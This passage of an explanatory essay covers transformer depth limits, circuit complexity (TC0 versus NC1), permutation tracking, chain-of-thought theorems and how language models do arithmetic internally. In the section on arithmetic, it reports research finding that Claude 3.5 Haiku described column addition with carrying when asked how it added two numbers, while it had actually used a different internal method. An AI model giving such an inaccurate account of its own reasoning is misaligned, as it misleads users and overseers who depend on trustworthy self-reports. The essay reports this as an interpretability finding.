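If a model stores vectors in a lasting memory and later works on them again, its opaque depth has no limit that depends only on L, T and D, because each visit can build on the last. A text diffusion model improves a whole draft over many rounds. If only readable text passes between rounds, its opaque depth is that of a single round, although its total chain of steps grows with every round. The total chain also grows as a model writes out a chain of thought, so opaque depth limits only what a model can do between one readable point and the next.

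Ordinary transformers are getting deeper only slowly. Redwood Research found that the depth of open models has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many parameters per token is about twice as deep. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000. Extrapolating from past growth in training compute, Redwood expects depth to double every three to four years unless developers change the design.

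### What the counts leave out

The physicist's total includes all three hours, even a coffee break, and the whole brain, much of which is busy with tasks unrelated to the page, such as seeing and sitting upright. If only a tenth of the brain contributed, and for only one hour, the total would fall by a factor of 30, which is small next to Carlsmith's ten-thousandfold range.

False starts matter more for the serial count. The physicist's million steps form one chain only if each depends on the last. Suppose the physicist tries six approaches for 20 minutes each, one after another, and the sixth works. A system with enough parallel hardware could try all six at once and finish in 20 minutes. Parallel hardware would not help if the physicist chose each new approach because of how the last one had failed. Two pages that each took three hours to write can therefore pose very different problems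 for a shallow predictor.

The count of the model's computation for the page leaves out its training. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on, say, 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, using the approximation 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The physicist also had thirty years of prior life, which come to about 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ a second. On these very rough figures, the two had about the same amount of preparation and differ greatly only in the computation done while writing the page.

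Training is also serial, since each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Redwood Research points out that a naive reading of the definition would therefore give every model an enormous depth, and leaves training out of the count. Leaving it out makes sense for the page too, because the physicist's calculation is new and no update could have included it.

The last prediction on the page can draw on the results computed at earlier tokens, and therefore on nearly all of the 3 × 10¹³ operations, but it passes through the same number of layers as every other prediction.

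The model also never processes the 450 deleted words. *Process vs. Product*, a blog post from the time when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, objects to training on finished text mainly because models get stories without the editing and working code without the debugging. It reports that GPT-4 failed to multiply 3,523 by 5,573 in all ten attempts. The post was too pessimistic about models learning to work through long tasks in writing. It is right that finished text omits most of the process, but a model only has to predict the final words, and it may not need the drafts for that. The difference between the order of writing and the order on the page is a bigger problem for the model. In the papers that Le and colleagues followed, 57% of writing sessions mixed three or more purposes, such as drafting, planning and revising. The model has to predict the opening sentence first, even though the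 physicist may have written it last, with the rest of the page on the screen.

### When effort matters to prediction

These counts don't show whether three hours of work made the page harder to predict. Classical information theory can't show this either, because it assumes a predictor with unlimited computation. If the result of the calculation follows from the facts already on the page, the physicist's working adds no information about it in classical terms.

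Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition to take account of the predictor. Let X be what the predictor can read, Y what it has to predict, and V the set of prediction rules it is able to use. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) for any rule f in V,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without X. The second quantity is the usable information: the number of bits that reading X saves a predictor limited to V. If V includes every possible rule, it equals ordinary mutual information.

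Their main example is an encrypted message. It contains as much information about the sender's plans, in the classical sense, as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computation could decode it. But it has almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the cipher. Decrypting the message therefore creates usable information, whereas a classical theorem states that processing data can never add information in the classical sense. Usable information also depends on direction. A text has a great deal of usable information about its hash, but the hash has hardly any about the text, which is why Yudkowsky's list of hashes is hard to predict.

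For the physicist's page, let X be everything before the result, Y the result, and W the notebook with the working. The value of the notebook to the predictor is

H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, W).

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls a quantity of this kind usable conditional information. Suppose the result is one of 1,024 equally likely numbers, and a model that can't do the calculation in one pass narrows it down to 64 with a rough estimate. The estimate gives the model 4 of the 10 bits, leaving 6 missing. If the model can finish the calculation with the notebook, the notebook adds 6 bits of usable information for this model and none for a model that can do the whole calculation itself.

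So an author's effort can affect how hard a page is to predict, but the formula doesn't include the hours spent. If the physicist spends a fourth hour checking a calculation that was already correct, the page stays the same and is no harder to predict.

If V contains every rule that an architecture could compute with some setting of its parameters, H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss any training could reach (B in the previous section). Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from a sample when V is simple enough. For a large transformer, researchers have to use a trained model's loss instead, which may be higher than B.

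The same idea applies to single tokens. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which compares the probability a model assigns to the actual outcome with and without the extra text. The notebook would probably raise the probability of most of the 530 tokens on the page only slightly, but it might greatly raise the probability of the few that state the result. The value can also be negative. If the notebook contained five failed approaches, a model might rely on one of them and assign the right answer a lower probability than it would without the notebook.

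Finzi and colleagues add a distinction between two kinds of information in a text. Time-bounded entropy is the part that a predictor with limited time cannot predict, and epiplexity is the rest, the structure that the predictor can learn. They estimate epiplexity roughly as the area between the training loss curve and its final value. They show that a limited predictor can learn more structure than there was in the process that produced the data.

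Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, producing patterns that move across the grid and collide. A predictor with unlimited computation needs only the rules, but one that can't run them far enough ahead has to learn what kinds of patterns there are and how they behave, which isn't stated in the rules. Similarly, a model that can't repeat the physicist's calculation might learn from thousands of papers which terms usually cancel and how large the answers tend to be. The physicist may never have noticed these regularities, and didn't need them to write the page.

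## Multiplying permutations with and without written steps

A calculation that takes an author many steps may still fit in one forward pass, because a quicker method may reach the same answer. For example, adding numbers in pairs, with all the pairs added at the same time, takes fewer rounds than adding them one by one. To show that a model's depth limits it, researchers therefore need a task that probably has no quick enough method. Their standard example is tracking five objects through a long list of shuffles. Each shuffle is a permutation, and doing one after another is called composing or multiplying them.

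### Four shuffles by hand

Five cards start in the order ABCDE. Five digits can describe any shuffle of them. The first digit is the old position of the card that ends up first, the second is the old position of the card that ends up second, and so on. Here are four shuffles, applied one after another.

| Shuffle | What it does | Cards afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 21345 | swaps the first two cards | B A C D E |
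| 23451 | moves the first card to the end | A C D E B |
| 32145 | swaps the first and third cards | D C A E B |
| 12453 | moves the third card to the end | D C E B A |

The last column is the running product. Each line depends only on the line above it and one shuffle, so someone who writes the column down only has to apply one shuffle at a time. Swapping the first two shuffles gives CBDEA after two steps instead of ACDEB, so counting how often each shuffle occurs isn't enough to find the product.

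Two people could save time by working in parallel. One combines the first two shuffles into the single shuffle 13452, while the other combines the last two into 32451. Doing 13452 and then 32451 gives DCEBA, as before. Four shuffles take two rounds this way, and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but a transformer has the same number of layers for a list of any length. Is there a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds?

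### Circuits of fixed depth

Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute one bit from other bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth, as before, is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for every length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

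TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve if its depth stays fixed and its size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A gate can have any number of inputs, and the circuits can use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting easy. TC0 includes sorting, adding n numbers and multiplying two long integers.

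In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of n. Combining shuffles in pairs takes logarithmic depth, so tracking the cards is in NC1. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, because two-input gates can compute a majority vote in logarithmic depth.

In 1989 David Barrington proved that composing shuffles of five cards is complete for NC1, which means that one can rewrite any NC1 problem as a list of such shuffles. The proof builds logic gates out of shuffles. Suppose P moves the first card to third place, and Q moves the third card to the end. Doing P, doing Q, undoing P and then undoing Q turns ABCDE into DBACE. If you leave out P and its undoing, Q and its undoing cancel, and the cards return to ABCDE. The same happens if you leave out Q and its undoing. So if the list includes P and its undoing only when one bit is 1, and Q and its undoing only when another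 bit is 1, it works as an AND gate, because the order of the cards changes only when both bits are 1.

The combined shuffle moves three cards in a cycle, as P and Q do, so relabelling the places lets it serve as an input to another gate. One extra fixed shuffle negates a gate's output, and every other gate can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth c log₂ n becomes a list of about n²ᶜ shuffles, which is a fixed power of n.

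With four or fewer cards, nesting this trick three levels deep always puts the cards back where they started. Mathematicians call such systems of shuffles solvable, and TC0 circuits can compose long lists of shuffles from them. If TC0 circuits could do the same for all shuffles of five cards, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. The standard conjecture is that they differ.

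### One forward pass as a circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single pass of a transformer stays inside TC0. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers L and a vector of c log n bits at each position, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. A vector of this size can point to a few other positions but can't store the whole text.

Their proof relies on lookup tables. There are only nᶜ different strings of c log n bits, so a circuit of depth 3 can store the output of any function for every one of them and still have an acceptable size. It has one AND gate to recognise each possible input, and an OR gate for each output bit. A transformer then becomes a circuit in the following steps:

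1. A table turns each token and its position into a vector. The depth is 3.
2. In each layer, a table gives the attention score for every pair of positions, all at the same time. The depth is 3.
3. The circuit adds up the n scores for each position, so that it can turn them into shares of a total. Majority gates can add n numbers, with the usual rounding, in some fixed depth, d₊.
4. A table multiplies each vector by its share. The depth is 3.
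5. The circuit adds the n weighted vectors. The depth is d₊.
6. A table replaces the feed-forward network and the other operations on single positions. The depth is 3.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat for every layer, so the total depth is

3 + (9 + 2d₊) L.

For the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, this is 561 + 124d₊. The number isn't comparable with the 11,500 basic operations counted earlier, because one of these gates can have thousands of inputs. The formula doesn't include the length of the text, because a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

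Together with Barrington's theorem, this means that no transformer of this kind can track five cards through lists of every length, unless TC0 equals NC1. The result holds for all parameter settings, so better training would not help. The list fully determines the final arrangement, so the entropy is zero, but on long enough lists the lowest loss the architecture can reach is above zero.

Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that can evaluate a TC0 circuit if the prompt contains a description of it. One pass can therefore do quite a lot of computation, provided it is parallel.

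### What the limit depends on

The theorem is about lists whose length has no limit. For any fixed length, a big enough model could handle every list, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their result doesn't rule out solving hard problems on short inputs.

The theorem also counts a single wrong answer as failure. On most tasks, a model that failed on a few odd inputs would still predict very well, but with shuffles, a circuit that did well on random lists would help to solve all lists. One can disguise any list by inserting a random shuffle and its inverse between neighbouring steps and merging them with the steps on either side. Adding random shuffles at the two ends makes the list completely random, and the original answer can still be recovered from the new one. Using a stronger form of this argument, *Ceiling of a Task* shows that for the 60 shuffles made of an even number of swaps, a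 fixed-depth circuit's accuracy on long random lists is at most 1/60, the rate for guessing, plus a margin that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

If all 120 shuffles are allowed, the model can rule out half of the arrangements by tracking whether the list contains an even or odd number of swaps in total. This reduces its uncertainty by exactly one bit, from the 6.9 bits of a blind guess among 120 arrangements to 5.9 bits.

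What a transformer can compute also depends on the precision of its numbers. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any computer program assumed unlimited precision, which no real machine has. If each number instead has a fixed number of bits, however long the text gets, a pass falls into an even smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Mathematicians proved decades ago, without relying on any conjecture, that AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s.

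For five cards, the limit does depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Conjectures about computation became less safe to rely on in autumn 2026. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts that in October OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that refute the exponential time hypothesis, which theorists had used for years to argue that problems were hard. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an Anthropic model also produced a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and that the proof passed an automated check.

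Neither result decides whether TC0 equals NC1, which appears to have still been an open question in early December 2026. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a paper from November, treats the claim that they differ as a conjecture. P versus NP was also open on 3 December, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) discussed it.

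The closest new result comes from an OpenAI paper of 24 November on matrix multiplication. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that outside researchers found a proof in it that the number of gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the list. For decades, the known bounds for circuits of this general kind had grown only in proportion to the input. But a circuit can check for duplicates in fixed depth by comparing all pairs at once, so the proof doesn't show that any problem lies outside TC0.

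Mathematicians can still prove only weak limits on fixed-depth circuits. *TC0 wires*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, gives the best known bound for deciding whether the number of 1s in an input is even. For n inputs, a circuit of depth d with majority-type gates needs about n^(1 + c^−d) connections, with c around 2.41. For a million inputs and a depth of 5, this is only about 1.2 million connections. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every c above 1, would show that TC0 and NC1 differ. One obstacle is that TC0 seems to contain functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Lower-bound proofs usually find a property that random functions have and easy ones lack, and this property would provide a test that distinguishes them.

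If TC0 equaled NC1, the argument about five cards would fail, but other limits could still hold. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem also implies that a transformer without written steps can't decide, for every set of simple if–then rules, whether the rules contradict each other. This result needs only the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

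*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without any such conjecture. The model receives L functions as tables and has to apply them in order to a starting value. A transformer with L layers needs vectors whose length grows as a power of n, but with one more layer, much shorter vectors are enough. The proof assumes limited precision and the mask that hides later text from each position. Without the mask, a much shallower model can do the task. Because the number of functions is fixed, the tables have to grow with n, so the theorem doesn't cover long lists of five-card shuffles. The power of n also depends on L, and the theorem gives little practical guidance about a model with 62 layers.

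### Shallow methods, and what training finds

A model may have enough layers for any list it will actually see. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read, such as the 120 arrangements of five cards. They proved that a transformer can track any such machine if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The transformer combines the steps in larger and larger groups, like the two people sharing the four shuffles. When the moves are solvable, as with four cards, a fixed depth is enough for inputs of any length.

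*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can also multiply permutations by repeating the same block of layers about log n times for an input of length n. The same depth is enough to check whether a chain of links connects two points in a network. Making the vectors longer is a far less efficient way to get these abilities.

The number of layers needed grows slowly with the number of shuffles. A text of 128,000 tokens has room for at most 128,000 shuffles, and combining them in pairs takes 17 rounds. If each round took three layers, 51 layers would be enough, and Gemma 3 27B has 62. So the TC0 theorem doesn't prevent a model of this size from tracking five cards over its whole context, though the model would need to have learned the method.

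Training often finds a worse solution. Liu and colleagues' models learned shortcuts that worked on lists like those in training but failed on longer ones. A model trained only on lists of up to 50 shuffles gets no extra benefit during training from a rule that also works for 500.

*Ceiling of a Task* tested small transformers on random lists of up to 128 shuffles, drawn from the 60 even ones. During training, the researchers gave the models the correct running product at every position. A two-layer model correctly tracked about the first 8 shuffles, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. Accuracy on the final answer collapsed at 16 shuffles for two layers and at 64 for four.

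Another experiment shows how much accuracy depends on training. The researchers replaced the shuffles with a system of 60 moves that combines four-card shuffles with turns of a five-position dial. The system is solvable, so a fixed depth is enough in principle to get every answer right, but the four-layer models reached an accuracy of only 1/4 at 128 steps. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting moves, which narrows it to four possibilities, and guessed the rest. On a plain 60-position dial, where counting gives the whole answer, they made no errors.

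### Adding written steps

A model that can write out the running product needs to do only one multiplication per pass. It reads the last arrangement it wrote and the next shuffle, and looks up the result. For a list of n shuffles, it writes n arrangements, and its number of layers no longer matters much.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of written steps. If the number of steps grows in proportion to n, a transformer with suitable parameters can track any machine with a fixed set of states, including the five cards. If the number can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The proofs assume a small change to how each layer normalises its input.

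*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit with T gates if it writes T steps. At each step, it reads the earlier values it needs and writes the value of one gate. Its vectors have to grow with log n so that it can locate the right earlier tokens.

A few written steps add very little. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a short proof that a chain of thought of logarithmic length still leaves the system inside TC0. Suppose the model can write only the symbols 0 and 1, and stops after 3 log₂ n of them. There are then only n³ possible texts. A wide circuit can check all of them in parallel to find the one in which every symbol is what the model would have chosen, then read the answer from that text. A larger vocabulary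 increases the exponent but doesn't change the argument.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What fixed-depth transformers can do |
|---|---|
| None, or a fixed number | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Track five cards, or any other machine with a fixed set of states |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem in P |

The last two rows are about which parameters exist. As with the one-pass results, training may not find them.

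These theorems need the written tokens to have content. Suppose that before answering, the model reads a row of dots, or special "pause" tokens that developers have trained it to use. It knows what these tokens are in advance, so it can process them all in the same pass. They give it more positions to work in, but hardly any more depth. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with enough blank tokens, transformers can solve all the problems in TC0 and no others. (They use an idealised form of attention and a strict definition of the class.)

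Blanks can help with a task made up of many independent checks, such as finding whether any three numbers in a long list add up to zero. But if the conjecture holds, they can't give a model the depth to track five cards through ever longer lists.

### Erasing the chain of thought

The theorems about chain of thought show what some transformer could do with written steps. *Ceiling of a Task* is about how much an existing model depends on what it wrote. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that circuits of a given fixed depth, with size up to a given power of n, can reach on it. The ceiling is 1 for a task in TC0 and, assuming the conjecture, about 1/60 for multiplying long lists of the 60 even shuffles.

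The paper's necessity theorem concerns a model whose chain of thought is replaced with other text before it answers. If the replacement doesn't depend on what the model wrote, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, regardless of how developers trained the model. The replacement and the final pass together form one shallow circuit, so the long computation behind the original chain no longer contributes to the answer.

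A second theorem limits how closely a shallow process can imitate the model's chains. If a model is right 90% of the time on a task with a ceiling of 10%, the chains from any shallow process must differ from the model's own by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Otherwise, one could give the imitation chains to the model and beat the ceiling. By the last theorem, a shallow circuit can extract the answer from a completed chain at least as accurately as the model does.

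The small transformers matched these predictions closely. Four-layer models that wrote the running product got every list of up to 128 shuffles right. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the same as guessing (0.0167). Accuracy also fell in models that the researchers had trained further by rewarding only correct final answers. On lists of 32 shuffles, these models scored between 0.709 and 0.804 with their written steps and no more than 0.019 without them.

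The researchers also trained models to write only every second running product, or every third, and so on, so that each written step had to combine several shuffles. None of these models did better than guessing. Four layers can easily combine two shuffles, and other four-layer models in the paper tracked 30 shuffles without any written steps, so this failure must come from training and has less to do with the theorems than the other results do.

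The researchers also gave the open Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) a version of the task in words. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object, gave a table of what each rotation does, and asked for the final orientation after 4 to 16 rotations. With its full chain of thought, the largest model was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. With filler in place of the chain, or no chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length. They did just as badly when the rotations formed one of the solvable systems, for which a shallow method exists. Dozens of layers are surely enough for four lookups, so here too the models had not learned to do in one pass what their depth probably allows.

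The open models lost the most accuracy on competition mathematics. The researchers let four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, finish their reasoning, then replaced it with filler and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still answered 13% to 33% of these problems correctly, and the largest model scored highest. On the AIME, an American contest for strong school students, Qwen3-32B lost 69 points on the 2025 problems and 82 on the 2024 ones.

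Other changes to the text suggest that the final pass does little more than find the answer in it. Putting the sentences of the chain in random order changed accuracy by at most 0.045. Scrambling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, though the correct answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the scrambled texts. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the 2024 AIME problems right, and in 38% of cases that half already stated the answer.

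This is good evidence that these models did the work in writing, but weaker evidence that they had to. Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on AIME without written steps, and theorems about growing inputs don't establish it, because a contest problem has a fixed, short length. The developers had also trained these models to reason at length before answering, and a model trained to answer at once might keep more of its accuracy without written steps.

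### A last line that depends on unwritten work

Suppose a web page lists 200 random even shuffles of five cards and then gives the final arrangement. If the page also shows the arrangement after each shuffle, a predictor needs one lookup per line and can have almost no loss on any of the arrangements. If the author kept those steps in a notebook, a predictor without enough depth, or without a method for using it, can only guess among the 60 possible final arrangements, for a loss of 5.9 bits. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the missing steps would give this predictor 5.9 bits of usable information.

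A large model might memorise the answers to a good part of the roughly 13 million lists of four even shuffles, but there are about 10³⁵⁵ lists of 200, too many for stored answers to help much. The author needs only patience and paper to work through a list of 200, so the resulting text is easier to write than to predict in one pass, as Yudkowsky argued some texts can be. But that difficulty doesn't make the predictor highly capable. Training rewarded the four-layer models in the experiments for tracking 128 shuffles, yet without written steps they ended up guessing.

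Most prose doesn't work like a list of shuffles. A story may mention a key twenty times as it changes hands, but a reader only needs to find the latest mention to know who has it. The closing balance in a set of accounts is a sum. Whether a light is on after many flicks of a switch depends only on whether the number of flicks is even. A transformer can work out all of these in parallel in one pass. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* notes that language models usually read a single event correctly but have difficulty combining many.

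Few readers could follow 200 shuffles in their heads, so an author who wants them to keep up will restate the order of the cards from time to time, and the predictor can work from the latest restatement. Long chains of dependent steps without such reminders are more likely in program outputs, move-by-move game records, answer keys and the results of calculations. These chains probably make up a small share of training text, though nobody seems to have measured it.

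The card task may understate the problem for such texts. All 200 shuffles are on the page, so the hidden work can't be much longer than the text, and combining the shuffles in pairs shortens it to eight rounds. But an author's unwritten work can be any length. A climate scientist can describe a simulation in one paragraph and give the result after a million time steps in the next sentence. If each step depends on the one before and no shortcut exists, a model would need far more depth than the logarithm of the paragraph's length to compute that result in one pass.

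## Arithmetic and planetary orbits: rules of thumb in trained predictors

A model may fail in a single pass because it has too little depth, or because it learned a rule that gives only part of the answer, as the four-layer transformers did on the solvable system of 60 moves. To find out how common the second problem is, researchers have to examine what trained models compute. They often start with arithmetic, where every problem has one right answer and several recognisably different ways to reach it.

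### A subtraction inside Llama 3

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that four open models neither memorise the answers to arithmetic problems nor calculate them the way a person subtracts on paper, working from right to left and borrowing where necessary. Their main example is Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta that represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so after "226 − 68 =" it has to produce all of "158" in one pass.

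The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the model matter. They ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the output of every component. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with the stored one. If the swap makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, that component contributes to the answer. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the final position, where the feed-forward networks in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers left only the important components intact and set the rest to their average outputs, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct token.

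The researchers then tested single neurons. A neuron in a feed-forward network responds to certain inputs, and its response raises the scores of certain tokens. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for correct answers, and 91% of these matched a pattern that a person can describe. Some respond when a number lies in a certain range, some when it leaves a certain remainder after division (for example, when the first number is even), some when it has a certain pattern of digits, and some when the two numbers are equal.

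In "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. It can't single out 158, but the effects of many neurons add up:

score(r) = Σₙ aₙ vₙ(r),

where aₙ is the strength of neuron n's response to the prompt and vₙ(r) is how much it favours the answer r. Suppose, as a simplified example, that one group of neurons favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and another favours answers from 100 to 165. Only 158 meets all three conditions, though 22 other numbers below 1,000 meet two of them. If each group adds 2 to the scores it favours, softmax gives 158 a probability of about 11%. If each adds 10, the probability is 99.9%.

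Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", and they tested it by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other patterns still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their patterns fit the problem, brought accuracy close to zero. Llama 3 8B had more suitable neurons on average for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but they added less to the score of the correct answer.

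Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training. The heuristic neurons found in the finished model appeared gradually, and even the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic relied on heuristics for its accuracy. There was no sign that the model had used a different method first. These findings may not apply to models that read numbers one digit at a time, because column arithmetic needs separate digits.

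### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path combines "about 36" with "about 60" to estimate a sum near 92. A parallel path handles only the final digits, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

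Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 always picks out the right one. Together, the rough estimate and the last digit therefore give exact two-digit sums. The method also suits a model with limited depth, because the model can work on both paths at the same time. In column addition, the tens can't be finished until the carry from the ones is known.

Asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it in one pass. The training text includes many descriptions of column addition, and a model can predict those descriptions well without using column addition itself. (The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it finds may be an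 artefact of the tools.)

The model also uses the rule for 6 and 9 outside sums. For example, the rule became active on a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the rule with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model worked out the year from the volume number and what it had stored about the journal, whereas an author would have copied it from the article.

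Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for this kind of reuse in three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They posed the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and Python code, and found a core of neurons that all three formats used. When a model got a calculation right in one format but wrong in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The copied activity probably already encodes the answer, so this result is better evidence of where the model stores the answer than of how it calculates it. Still, the shared neurons are more than a collection of tricks for particular phrasings, since they work in all three formats.

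Other researchers describe the mechanism as a single method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles round as it advances. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, the circling part has several periods, including 10 for the last digit and 2 for odd and even. Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. If ten digits share a full circle, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

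Nikankin and colleagues regard these periodic features as only part of the mechanism. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a helix encodes a number's rough size in the position along its length and the last digit in the angle around it, and these are the two quantities that Claude's paths compute.

### The middle digits of a product

Estimating a product's rough size and working out its last digit are not enough to multiply long numbers. The product of two four-digit numbers has up to eight digits. An estimate gives the first one or two, and the last few digits of the factors give the last few of the product, but the middle digits depend on nearly every digit of both factors.

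Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two factors. The running total for digit k is

tₖ = (the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + ⌊tₖ₋₁ / 10⌋,

where the last term is the carry, which is zero for the first digit. Digit k of the product is the remainder when tₖ is divided by 10. For Anna's 47 × 86, t₀ is 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 4. Then t₁ is 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 84, which gives another 4 and a carry of 8, and t₂ is 4 × 8 + 8 = 40. The product is 4,042. For two four-digit numbers, digit 3 needs four products of its own and a carry that depends on six more.

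Multiplication of long integers is in TC0, so the limit on fixed-depth circuits doesn't rule out doing it in one pass, even though the carries look like a chain that gets longer as the numbers do.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The models read and wrote numbers backwards so they could begin with the easy last digit. After ordinary training, a two-layer model got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the whole products. Neither 60 passes through the training examples nor a 12-layer model gave better results. The two-layer model first learned the last two digits and the leading one, then the third from the right, but never learned the four in between.

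But two layers are enough, as the researchers showed by training another two-layer model with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included written working between the question and the answer. After every pass through the examples, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The trained model got every test product right without writing any steps. Its first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at various positions in the text, and its second layer collects the results needed for each digit of the answer.

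Another two-layer model reached 99% without seeing written working. Alongside the usual training, the researchers added a small extra output and trained the model to use it to predict the running total tₖ at each digit.

So the architecture could express the method, but ordinary training did not find it. The lowest loss that two layers can reach on these products is close to zero, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from training. Bai and colleagues describe the failed models as stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the parameters no longer help although a much better setting exists. One plausible reason is that partial progress on a middle digit barely lowers the loss. If a model leaves even one product out of a running total, its guess at that digit is often little better than chance. Christiano's encrypted game of rock paper scissors has the same difficulty in a more extreme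 form.

Some models succeed at the task. Bai and colleagues cite one with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) describes work that raised accuracy on five-digit factors from 0% to 99.9% by combining changes such as reversing the digits, adding layers and starting with shorter numbers. These gains hold only for numbers of the length used in training.

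Wei also disputes that multiplication inherently needs information from distant digits. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, trained on binary numbers of up to 6 digits, learned this local rule and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error. This shows how much easier the same task can be to learn when the data are arranged differently. It doesn't show that one pass is enough, because the network had to apply its rule 4,106 times.

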